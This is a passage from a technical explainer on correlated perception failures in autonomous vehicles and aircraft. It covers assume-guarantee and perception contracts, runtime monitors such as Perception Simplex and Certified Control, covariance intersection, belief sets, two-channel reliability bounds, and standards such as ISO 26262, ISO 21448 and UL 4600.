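| Grid with obstacles | Interval: 5.5% failed, 80.5% stuck | Single belief: 16% failed, 52.5% stuck | 38% |
| Refuelling | Single belief: 0% failed, 84% stuck | Latest observation only: 3% failed, 0% stuck | 3.6% |

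In the first two tests, the more cautious shield is safer unless stopping is extremely dangerous. In the refuelling test, it loses its advantage if just one stop in 28 causes an accident. It also completes only 16% of runs, compared with 97% for the other shield.

The value of h also depends on the conditions that make a vehicle stop. Suppose 1% of stops cause a collision in clear weather and 10% do in fog, where drivers behind see the stopped car too late. If 90% of stops happen in fog, the average risk is 9.1% per stop, so testing stops only in clear weather would underestimate the risk by a factor of about nine. Fog could also make many cars with the same software stop on the same road at once.

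Engineers can include stopping among the actions the shield checks and model what might happen afterwards. But the shield then needs further predicates, such as "no vehicle is close behind" or "the hard shoulder is clear". The car's perception component supplies these too, so the fog that made the car stop can also make them wrong.

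## What happens to assume-guarantee contracts when one condition breaks several of them?

An *assume-guarantee contract* is a promise that a component behaves as specified whenever its stated assumption holds. Contracts let engineers verify a car in parts, which helps when different suppliers build the sensors, the perception software and the brakes. If one supplier changes its part, engineers need new evidence only for that part.

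Contracts can tolerate many kinds of dependence between errors, but they are vulnerable when they share an assumption. Several may assume good visibility, for example, so fog can void them all at once.

### How two contracts combine

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for calculating with contracts. It represents a contract as a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if G holds in every environment where A holds. If A is false, the component may do anything.

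Suppose a car has these two contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Visibility is at least 100 metres | The estimated distance is within 2 metres of the true one |
| Controller | The estimated distance is within 2 metres of the true one, and the road is dry | The car stops before the obstacle |

Together, the two contracts guarantee that the car stops before the obstacle if visibility is at least 100 metres and the road is dry. The perception guarantee satisfies half of the controller's assumption. Visibility and a dry road remain as conditions because neither component controls them.

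In general, two contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) combine into a contract with

- guarantee: (A₁ implies G₁) and (A₂ implies G₂)
- assumption: (A₁ and A₂) or (A₁ and not G₁) or (A₂ and not G₂).

The last two terms of the assumption describe cases where a component breaks its contract. Incer and colleagues drop them from the final result, which makes the combined contract simpler but slightly weaker.

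Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply a similar rule to perception. They write ⟨A, M, P⟩ to mean that any system that contains M and satisfies A also has the safety property P. Let M₁ be the controller and the vehicle's motion, and M₂ the sensor and the network. Then

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ and M₂ together, P⟩.

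Engineers can prove the first condition with established methods. The second is much harder to prove because the camera and network must satisfy A in every environment.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois choose A partly by measuring the network's errors. Their *perception contract* assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It must meet two conditions:

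- *Conformance*: in every environment considered, the network's estimate in state x lies in M(x).
- *Correctness*: the system stays safe even if the controller receives any estimate in M(x) at each step.

Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder. If both conditions hold, the system is safe no matter how the errors depend on each other, because the proof covers the worst estimate in the set at every step.

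*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The landing approach begins 2.3 kilometres from touchdown, and the aircraft has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The environment varied in ambient brightness and sun angle.

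The algorithm fits a contract to 40,000 sampled estimates and calculates which positions the aircraft could reach under it. If any of these positions lie outside the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions that cause large errors, and tries again. After 12 rounds, it produced a contract that satisfied the correctness condition.

The remaining lighting conditions did not form a simple range. The algorithm removed many very dim and very bright conditions. It also removed some with nearly normal brightness where the sun was 14 to 23 degrees from the runway's direction, because glare hid the key points. The network worked reliably at the same sun angles when the ambient light was dimmer. A contract that assumed only "adequate daylight" would not account for this interaction between brightness and sun angle.

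Only 92.4% of the sampled estimates conformed to the contract. In 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, 98.6% of the estimates conformed, and every landing stayed inside the boxes. Under the rejected conditions, eight of ten landings went outside the boxes. The method therefore separated good conditions from bad ones well, but 30 successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate under the accepted conditions is below about 10%.

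The safety theorem also requires every estimate to conform, but on average nearly 14 of the roughly 1,000 estimates in each landing did not. When only some estimates conform, the order of the errors matters again, because 14 in a row just before touchdown could cause a crash. Li and colleagues also note that the measured conformance rate applies only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

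### Correcting perception while the car drives

A car does not know its true state, so it cannot look up M(x) on the road. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the contract in reverse. Given an estimate y, they find every state that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x).

The controller then acts as if the system were in the riskiest of these states. If a vehicle could be anywhere from 20 to 30 metres ahead, the car brakes as if the distance were 20 metres.

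The safety proof assumes that an action safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others. This is reasonable for braking but harder to justify for steering, because a car that might be near either edge of its lane could need to steer left or right.

Miao and colleagues tested the method in 54 simulated cruise-control scenarios, which combined three roads, three controllers and six weather settings. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With real perception networks, the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, but the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by only 2.8% on average.

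All 12 remaining failures occurred in the four worst of the five fog and rain settings. Miao and colleagues attribute them to true states that lay outside the sets calculated by a second network they had trained. On separate test data, these sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. But the correction relies on the same camera estimates it is meant to correct, so bad weather can make both the estimates and the correction wrong. The controller also mattered, since one accounted for nine of the failures and another for none.

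### The weakest assumption a controller needs

Păsăreanu and colleagues choose A without reference to the network. They first check that the taxiing aircraft from earlier sections is safe with perfect perception. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and work backwards from each failure to find the sequences of estimates that could cause it. Excluding those sequences gives the *weakest assumption*. A perception component keeps the modelled system safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

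The assumption shows which errors are harmless. The network can produce nine estimates, each combining one of three positions with one of three headings. If the aircraft is right of the centre line and pointing right, only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine estimates produce a left turn, so two wrong estimates are harmless in this case. If the aircraft is right of the line but pointing straight, six estimates are acceptable. An industrial partner uses these results to help write requirements for the network.

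Păsăreanu and colleagues also derived a stricter version that refers only to the network's estimates, so it can serve as a run-time monitor. Suppose the aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight, but the network estimates that it is pointing left. The controller turns right. If the network's next estimate is the same, another right turn would exceed the heading limit, so the monitor aborts the run.

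The monitor works however wrong the estimates are and however long the error lasts, because each command in the model has exactly one effect, so the starting position and the commands determine where the aircraft is. A slippery surface or a gust of wind could move the aircraft away from the position the model predicts. The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate model of the aircraft's motion instead of on correct perception.

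Aborted runs are the other drawback. The probability of an abort approached 1 as runs got longer, although it grew more slowly with a more accurate network. The monitor turns perception errors into stops, which can themselves be dangerous.

A perception contract shows where a particular network is good enough, but it requires data and a list of environmental conditions. The weakest assumption can be derived without these, but it does not show whether any real network satisfies it. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove formally that a network does.

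The paper leaves systems with both a camera and a lidar to future work, and suggests dividing the assumption into one for each component. This would need care, because separate limits on each sensor's error rate would not cover joint failures.

### Contracts with probabilities

Since no perception component is always right, some contracts include probabilities. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, define the probability of a contract as the share of runs in which A implies G. If two contracts have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the union bound gives

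P(both hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Two contracts that each hold with probability 99% therefore both hold with probability at least 98%, whatever the dependence between their failures. The probability is exactly 98% if the failures never coincide, 98.01% if they are independent and 99% if they always coincide. The system is serial, meaning it needs both contracts to hold, so positive dependence between failures makes it more reliable.

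But both rates must apply to the same operating conditions. Suppose the perception contract holds in 99% of runs in clear weather and 80% in fog, and 10% of runs are in fog. It then holds in 97.1% of runs overall. If the controller contract holds in 99% of these runs, both contracts hold in at least 96.1%. Using the perception rate from clear weather alone would give 98%.

The definition also counts every run in which the assumption is false as a success. Suppose visibility is adequate in 90% of runs, and perception is accurate in 99% of those but in none of the others. The contract then holds in 99.1% of runs, although perception is accurate in only 89.1%. If visibility were adequate in only half of runs, the contract's probability would rise to 99.5%. Engineers can conclude little from this probability unless they also know how often the assumption holds.

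*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) instead puts probabilities inside the assumption and the guarantee. An assumption could be "visibility is at least 100 metres with probability 99.9%", and a guarantee "at every moment, the distance error is below 2 metres with probability 99%".

These probabilities apply to each moment separately, which keeps the calculations manageable. Like conformal coverage for single frames, they do not determine how often a whole run contains an error.

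### One assumption behind three contracts

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a monitor have separate contracts that all assume visibility of at least 100 metres. When the assumption holds, each fails once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others, so all three fail together once in a billion runs. If visibility is below 100 metres in 1% of runs, the contracts guarantee nothing in those runs. The best upper bound they can give on the rate of all three failing together is then about 1 in 100, which is ten million times the rate when the assumption holds.

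The visibility condition appears only once in the combined contract, just as it would for a car with a single sensor, because "A and A and A" is the same as A. The combined contract does not show that three layers of protection depend on this condition, or how likely the condition is to be false. In fog, all three contracts still hold in the logical sense, because their assumption is false.

The monitor's contract is the most troubling, because a guarantee to warn of poor visibility is useless if the contract assumes good visibility. Engineers may overlook this if the assumption is worded differently, for example as "image contrast is normal".

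Two contracts can also depend on each other. The camera's contract might assume that the monitor stops the car in poor visibility, while the monitor's contract assumes that the camera's images are clear. Pacti will not combine two contracts if each component supplies inputs to the other and both assumptions depend on those inputs. But it cannot detect a common cause that the contracts omit, such as dirt on a window shared by both sensors.

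More specific assumptions make the overlap easier to see. If the camera needs 150 metres of visibility and the lidar needs 60, only the camera loses its guarantee at 100 metres. Engineers can then list which contracts still apply under each possible condition.

### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

ScenicProver, a tool from Vin and colleagues, addresses part of this problem. Engineers write a program that generates random driving scenes, so all the contracts refer to the same distribution of conditions. They can support each contract with simulated tests, a computer-checked proof or an explicit assumption. They can also write a second contract for scenes where the first one's assumption is false.

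One case study is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings, which is always within the error limit if at least two of them are.

Both manufacturers' conditions hold in 35% of scenes, where a proof replaces testing. Vin and colleagues could therefore spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the system was safe in 94.59% of runs, compared with 91.55% at the same confidence from testing the system as a whole.

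However, no weather in the simulation impairs more than one sensor. Rain and snow affect the laser, but the camera has the same small random errors in all weather, and the radar's errors depend only on the vehicle ahead. In reality, heavy rain could impair both the camera and the laser, and the median would be wrong if both gave similar false readings. The 94.59% therefore doesn't account for the shared failures that matter most. Vin and colleagues describe their case studies as simplified and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

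The second case study, a drone that flies along a wall, does include a common cause. Strong wind makes both the position estimates and the drone's response to commands less accurate. The guarantee was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from testing the whole system. The sensors and the drone's response to commands were all within their rated conditions in 53% of scenes, and the proof treats those scenes as safe.

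The remaining 0.19% risk therefore comes entirely from the other 47% of scenes, where the risk is about 0.4%. At a site where every flight was outside the rated conditions, the guarantee would fall to about 99.6% if the mix of those conditions stayed the same. An ordinary contract leaves out this dependence on how often conditions occur.

Vin and colleagues assume independence only when they multiply the confidence levels of separate pieces of evidence, so two at 99.9% give 99.8%. The union bound gives almost the same answer without the assumption. A flaw in the simulator is more serious, because it could affect every test and the confidence level does not account for it.

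### What researchers assume about perception

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery, extracted 423 assumptions and labelled each by subject. Only 8.5% of the labels concerned sensing and perception, while 53.8% concerned how researchers had modelled the system.

Safety was the most common guarantee, but assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind it than of those behind feasibility or performance. The reviewers conclude that many analyses rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate. They recommend that researchers state limits on noise, delays, missing measurements and detection rates, and test how the guarantee changes when those limits are relaxed.

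One paper cited as a good example assumes that at most a fixed number of measurements are missing in any window of a given length, which directly limits how long a run of misses can last.

The review labelled papers by hand and warns that some perception assumptions may have been counted under its broad "abstraction" label. The labels also don't record whether several components rely on the same assumption, so the review cannot show how common that is.

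### Checking an assumption with the same sensors

A car or aircraft can check some assumptions while it operates and switch to a safer mode when one fails. The best checks avoid the sensors whose contracts depend on the assumption being checked. In the landing study, the aircraft could check the lighting without the camera by calculating the sun's angle from the date, time, location and runway direction, and by measuring the ambient light with a separate light meter.

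Fog is harder to check independently. A camera or lidar can measure visibility by looking for distant objects, but if it finds none, either the road is clear or fog is hiding everything on it. Tesla's degradation monitor has this problem because it relies on the same cameras as the detector. A separate visibility sensor would help, but it would need its own contract, and mud or ice might cover it along with the other sensors.

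Even a perfect check of present conditions may detect a failed assumption too late. At 10 metres per second, the simulated landing takes nearly four minutes, during which a cloud can move away from the sun. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop, so its contracts have to assume that visibility will stay adequate until it has stopped. If the car drives into a dense fog bank, the check may detect that the assumption has failed, but the car then has to stop without the perception guarantees that its braking contract needs.

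## Which designs and arguments work without assuming independence?

If nobody knows how two detectors' errors are related, engineers can claim only the Fréchet upper bound, which is that both detectors fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails. A stronger guarantee that doesn't assume independence has to rely on some other fact, such as the straight path of a laser pulse or the absence of faults in a very short program. Its value depends on whether that fact still holds in the conditions that cause both detectors to fail together.

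### Checking a network with simple geometry

The *Simplex* architecture, an established pattern in control engineering, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one that takes over in an emergency. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to perception. Baidu's Apollo software, which detects objects with neural networks, drives the car, while a geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering searches the lidar data for obstacles. The car brakes if Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that Apollo has not reported and that the car might hit before it could stop.

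The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, and the algorithm calculates the slope of the line between the points where two neighbouring beams land. The slope is near zero on a flat road and near 90 degrees on the back of a car, so a jump of more than 10 degrees indicates an obstacle. The algorithm needs no training data and assigns no labels, because avoiding a collision only requires knowing where an object is.

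This simplicity lets Bansal and colleagues calculate which obstacles the algorithm must detect, given their height and distance and the angles of the beams. The distance at which detection is certain then determines a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where D is the distance available for stopping, a the braking deceleration and L the delay before braking starts. For their simulated car, the limit is 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour, which corresponds to a stopping distance of 21 metres. The lidar has a range of 100 metres, but its 32 beams are too widely spaced to guarantee detecting the back of a car from much further away.

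The calculation assumes a 10-millisecond delay, but the checking software's longest measured computing times add up to 48 milliseconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 metres per second.

The simulation had 2,400 runs, in which a car approached a stopped vehicle at various speeds and from various distances. In a third of the runs, Bansal and colleagues removed the vehicle from Apollo's reports. Below the speed limit, these runs had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked from the start, but above it they had more collisions.

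Bansal and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, with 7,565 labelled sightings of obstacles that the car could have hit. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections. After inspecting the other 163 by hand, they attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, so they counted no misses. Because the sightings come from only 16 scenes, this is weaker evidence than 7,565 independent tests would be. Even if the scenes were independent of each other, the algorithm could still fail in up to 17% of such scenes.

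The case for the design therefore depends mainly on the geometric proof, which holds regardless of how Apollo's errors are correlated, even if Apollo misses the same obstacle in every frame and in every car. But the proof covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It also leaves out the later steps that group points and filter out noise, where a fault could delete a real obstacle.

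### Requiring evidence that the road is clear

Jackson and colleagues doubt that a monitor with its own simplified perception can reliably prevent collisions and avoid needless braking while remaining simple enough to verify. They give the example of snow, which reflects lidar pulses. A monitor that ignored nearby reflections until they made up 10% of all points could miss a motorcycle, while a more sensitive one might brake for snowflakes. Software that can tell the two apart is harder to verify.

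In their alternative, *Certified Control*, the unverified controller interprets the scene but has to supply evidence for its conclusion. To continue driving, it sends the monitor a *certificate* containing the proposed action and a selection of lidar points. The lidar signs each point digitally, so the controller cannot invent any. The monitor then checks that:

- every point is beyond the car's stopping distance;
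- the points span the full width and height of the lane;
- the gaps between neighbouring points are below a set limit.

A pulse can reach a distant point only if nothing blocks its path. An obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would block at least one pulse, so a valid certificate rules out such an obstacle within stopping distance. The controller can leave out reflections from snow, but if it leaves out the points on a large obstacle, the monitor will reject the certificate because the resulting gap is too large.

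Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. When the path was clear except for confetti, the monitor accepted the certificates. When they altered the controller to discard the points on plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and they proved the monitor correct by hand. They did not measure how often it would fail or brake needlessly in traffic.

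A follow-up by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, adds checks that each group of points forms one connected object moving at a consistent speed. In one simulation, which recreated the Tempe crash, the monitor found that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed. This would have triggered emergency braking whatever label the controller had given the bicycle.

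Certificates are harder to design when safety depends on what an object is. A paper bag and a rock can leave the same hole in the lidar data, so the monitor may brake for either. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes the approach as promising for lane detection but uncertain for sign classification.

### When the checking sensor is degraded

Both designs rely on lidar, but they respond differently when its pulses do not return. Depth Clustering detects an obstacle only if lidar points land on it, so if fog absorbs the pulses, it detects nothing and the car keeps going. In Certified Control, missing points leave gaps in the certificate, so the car brakes. Guajardo and colleagues generalize this into the principle that only the presence of readings may count as evidence. Under this principle, fog that makes both the network and the lidar fail causes a stop, which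 has its own risks, instead of a collision at full speed.

The principle is hard to follow on an open road, where many beams hit nothing even in clear air. Guajardo and colleagues therefore let the certificate include points at infinite distance for the sky and for areas beyond the lidar's range. If the lidar also reports an infinite distance when fog absorbs a pulse, missing data still counts as evidence of a clear road. A shiny surface can cause a similar error by deflecting a pulse towards a more distant object. The digital signature does not rule out either error, because it proves only that the reading came from the lidar.

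Bansal and colleagues handle fog by lowering the speed limit. They estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, their simulated lidar would have a range of 10 metres, which gives a safe speed of 12.1 metres per second. In dense fog, its range would be only 1 metre. The guarantee would then not apply at any speed, because the algorithm needs a point on the ground in front of the obstacle, and the lidar's lowest beam normally reaches the ground 3.9 metres away.

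These estimates are probably too pessimistic because they attribute the lidar's entire range limit in clear air to absorption and scattering, even though returning light also weakens as it spreads out.

The more serious difficulty is that the geometric proof, although it does not depend on the network, does depend on a visibility monitor to measure the current lidar range, which Bansal and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Suppose the car enters haze at 17.71 metres per second and the monitor misses the drop in range. If the car first detects a stopped vehicle 10 metres ahead, it will still be travelling at about 13 metres per second when they collide.

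### Combining estimates when the correlation is unknown

*Covariance intersection* combines two position estimates when the correlation between their errors is unknown. Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that independence routinely fails when several robots or vehicles observe the same world. Ordinary fusion assumes independent errors and adds the inverse variances of the two estimates, so the result always appears more accurate than either one.

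Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the inverse covariance matrices instead. *State Estimation* (2026) gives the formula as

Σ⁻¹ = wΣ₁⁻¹ + (1 − w)Σ₂⁻¹,

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe the size and direction of the two estimates' errors, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The combined position is

x = Σ(wΣ₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − w)Σ₂⁻¹x₂).

Suppose a camera measures an obstacle's sideways position well but its distance poorly, while a radar does the opposite. The camera places the obstacle 44 metres ahead and the radar 40. If neither sensor's distance error is correlated with its own sideways error, the formula applies to each direction separately, with the same w for both. With w = ½, the variance of the distance is

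1 / (½ × 1/16 + ½ × 1/1) = 1.88 square metres,

and the combined distance is 40.2 metres. The table shows the standard deviation of the error in each direction.

| Estimate | Distance | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 4 m | 1 m |
| Radar | 1 m | 4 m |
| Combined, assuming independence | 0.97 m | 0.97 m |
| Combined by covariance intersection | 1.37 m | 1.37 m |

Ordinary fusion gives the same 40.2 metres here but a smaller estimated error. If the two distance errors were perfectly correlated, the true standard deviation would be 1.18 metres, which is larger than the ordinary fusion figure and smaller than the covariance intersection figure. If the errors may be dependent, the combined figure for each direction is slightly worse than that of the better sensor in that direction, but the combined estimate is good in both directions, while neither sensor's estimate is.

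The difference is much larger across successive frames. Suppose a camera's distance error has a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the error is identical in 100 successive frames. Ordinary fusion would give an error estimate of 0.2 metres, while covariance intersection would still give 2 metres. Like merging prediction sets, covariance intersection gives a pessimistic result when errors are independent. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) describes how to use partial knowledge of the covariances to tighten the bound.

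*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that the guarantee holds only if neither sensor's stated error is too small. If fog makes both sensors' errors five times their stated values, the combined error figure can also be five times too small. The method also cannot help with an obstacle that neither sensor detects, because there are no estimates to combine.

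A bound on the variance only weakly limits the probability of rare, large errors, which matter most for safety. If the errors in the example were normally distributed, a margin of 6.5 metres would limit dangerous overestimates of distance to one in a million. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average whatever its distribution, gives a margin of more than a kilometre. Covariance intersection therefore suits tracking and navigation better than proofs about very rare failures.

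### Keeping several possible states

A robot can also reduce the harm from correlated errors by preparing for several possible states instead of one best guess. In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) tested this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their software asks a model questions such as "Is the top shelf clear?" and uses the model's internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" to estimate how likely each statement about the scene is to be true. It multiplies these estimates to get a probability for each complete state, and removes impossible states, such as those with one object in two places.

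The software then builds a *belief set*, the smallest set of states whose estimated probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. It starts with the most likely state and changes one predicate at a time, always adding the next most likely state to the set. A planner then looks for actions that reach the goal from every state in the set.

The multiplication assumes that predicates are independent given the image. To test the effect of this assumption, Azran and Keren simulated a hidden disturbance, such as bad lighting, that reversed the probabilities of several predicates at once. They varied how often it occurred, from 0% to 50% of cases. Across this range, the belief sets contained the true state 84% to 98% of the time, while the accuracy of the single best guess fell as low as 3.8%. The table compares the two extremes for a target of 90%, in the test that disturbed closely linked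 predicates.

| Task and disturbance rate | True state in belief set | Best guess correct | Median states in set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked blocks, 0% | 89.6% | 66.7% | 2 |
| Stacked blocks, 50% | 94.8% | 32.6% | 8 |
| Groceries on tables, 0% | 84.1% | 19.2% | 22 |
| Groceries on tables, 50% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 88 |
| Household with hidden objects, 0% | 85.9% | 54.2% | 43 |
| Household with hidden objects, 50% | 88.4% | 19.5% | 139 |

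The sets preserved coverage by growing, at worst to 4.6 times the size of sets built with knowledge of the true dependence. The 84% figure occurs without any disturbance, so correlated errors did not cause it. The best guess for the grocery task was also poor to begin with, at 19%.

The simulation favoured the belief sets because it gave the software each predicate's correct average probability, with the disturbance included. When the disturbance occurred half the time, every affected probability was exactly 50%, and the software included more states because of that uncertainty. A network trained without fog might output "clear" with 99% confidence in fog, and the set would then stay small and leave out the true state.

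The 90% target also leaves plenty of room for error. In the earlier example of a dark shape across two lanes, treating the lanes as independent gave the state "both lanes blocked" a probability of 1% instead of the correct 10%. A belief set with a 99% target can leave that state out and so contain the true state only 90% of the time. Azran and Keren prove that their algorithm finds the right set for the probabilities it uses, but they state that this does not guarantee robustness when independence fails.

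In separate tests without simulated disturbances, planning with belief sets instead of the best guess raised the success rate from 17% to 33% for stacked blocks and from 71% to 80% for groceries. Belief sets are therefore useful for limiting the damage from uncertain perception, but they do not provide the kind of bound a car's safety case needs.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might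 have no design faults.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The proof has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, it never fails, so both channels can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
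2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. The probability of joint failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. B's design is fixed before the demand arrives, and whether it contains a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. Given p_A and p_B, the two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply.

The argument replaces "B fails on this demand" with "B has a fault somewhere". A difficult demand can make both channels fail, but it doesn't affect whether B's finished design contains a fault. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare this to drawing a ball from each of two urns, one containing possible demands and the other containing programs that a development process might produce.

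With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. This is an average over a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that the system fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. If every car in a fleet has the same B, there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect in all of them.

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them can be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect a mistake in the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the probability of a shared problem of this kind:

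P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which doubles the bound in the example to 2 in 100,000. If engineers reduced p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 each, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but shared causes would still keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

A learned channel can serve as A, but seldom as B. A single failure in testing disproves perfection, and image-recognition networks normally make some errors on test images. Once a network is known to be imperfect, p_B is 1, and the bound is no better than A's failure rate alone. Even a network with no observed failures would lack the main evidence for perfection, a proof of correctness, because engineers cannot produce one without a complete specification of what the network should recognise.

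Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement to *quasi-perfection*, which allows a failure rate so low that the channel will probably never fail in its lifetime. For a reactor with about 100 demands over 50 years, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands gives a 99% chance of no failures. For the same chance, a fleet of cars that meets a billion obstacles would need a rate of about 1 in 100 billion, which is far lower than tests of a network can show.

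The short monitor in Certified Control is a better candidate for channel B, but Littlewood and Rushby's argument applies to the whole channel, including its sensors. They mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in sensor data. That software had no separately designed backup.

Fog shows how much this matters. In the earlier example, channel A misses 5% of obstacles in fog, which accounts for 1% of obstacles, and 1 in 1,000 overall. Suppose B has a 99% chance of being perfect in clear weather but never works in fog. The product rule would give 10 joint misses per million obstacles, but the correct upper bound is

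0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.000505 × 0.01 ≈ 505 per million.

If the car drove only in clear weather, the bound would be 5 per million. A claim of possible perfection is therefore useful only with strict limits on where and when the car drives.

### Operating limits and the effect of a monitor

Engineers can restrict driving to conditions where they have measured how often the channels fail together. The safety case then uses this measured joint rate instead of multiplying the channels' individual failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that two channels both miss fewer than 1 obstacle in a million in the permitted conditions, testers need about 3 million independent encounters without a joint miss.

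A list of permitted conditions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it automatically excludes conditions that nobody has considered. Heavy smoke might have been one of these before the Zoox incident. With a permitted list, the car needs positive evidence that it is in a permitted condition. For example, if its map shows a road sign 150 metres ahead, and both the camera and the lidar detect it, each can see at least that far in that direction. If either fails to detect the sign, the car slows down. This works only where the map is current and has enough landmarks.

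To calculate the effect on overall risk, engineers have to include the monitor's failures and the accidents that stopping causes. In the original fog example, two detectors jointly miss about 25 obstacles per million in fog and 0.25 in clear weather. If every joint miss leads to an accident, then

accidents per million obstacles = 0.25 + 25m + hS,

where m is the fraction of joint misses in fog for which the monitor gives no alarm, S is the number of stops per million obstacles, and h is the probability that a stop causes an accident. Suppose a monitor recognises fog at 90% of foggy obstacles and stops the car each time, which makes S equal to 9,000.

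| Monitor | Accidents if 1 stop in 10,000 causes one | Accidents if 1 stop in 500 causes one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Gives no alarm for 10% of joint misses in fog | 3.7 | 20.8 |
| Gives no alarm for 50% of joint misses in fog | 13.7 | 30.8 |

Both monitors recognise 90% of fog, but the second often fails when the detectors do. If stopping is risky enough, the car is more dangerous with the second monitor than with no monitor.

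Avoiding fog before the journey begins can work better. If the operator used weather forecasts to cancel 80% of foggy driving, the accident rate would fall to about 5 per million without any emergency stops, provided the remaining fog was no worse than average. Forecasts also don't depend on the car's sensors. However, cancellations make the service less reliable, and some fog will still form without warning.

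### What safety standards require

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers may split a D requirement between two channels built to a lower grade, such as B for each, if they can show that the channels are sufficiently independent.

To support that claim, they carry out a *dependent-failure analysis*, looking for causes that could disable both channels and for failures in one channel that could spread to the other. Examples include a shared power supply, a common software fault and heat that affects neighbouring components. They have to show that the design prevents each plausible cause or controls its effects. The analysis is mainly qualitative and does not require estimating the covariance.

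A camera that cannot see through fog is working as designed, so ISO 26262 does not treat this as a malfunction. The limitation falls under ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance rather than by faults. Developers have to identify *triggering conditions*, such as fog or low sun, and assess whether they can lead to harm. They also need evidence that the remaining risk from unknown conditions is acceptably low. For a redundant system, this means checking whether one triggering condition can defeat several channels, because two detectors could pass a dependent-failure analysis for hardware and software faults and still share a serious weakness in fog.

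UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument supported by evidence. If the argument relies on redundancy, developers have to justify the claimed independence and address common causes of failure. For learned components, relevant evidence would include whether the channels share training data or labels. The earlier list of sensor faults omitted this kind of sharing.

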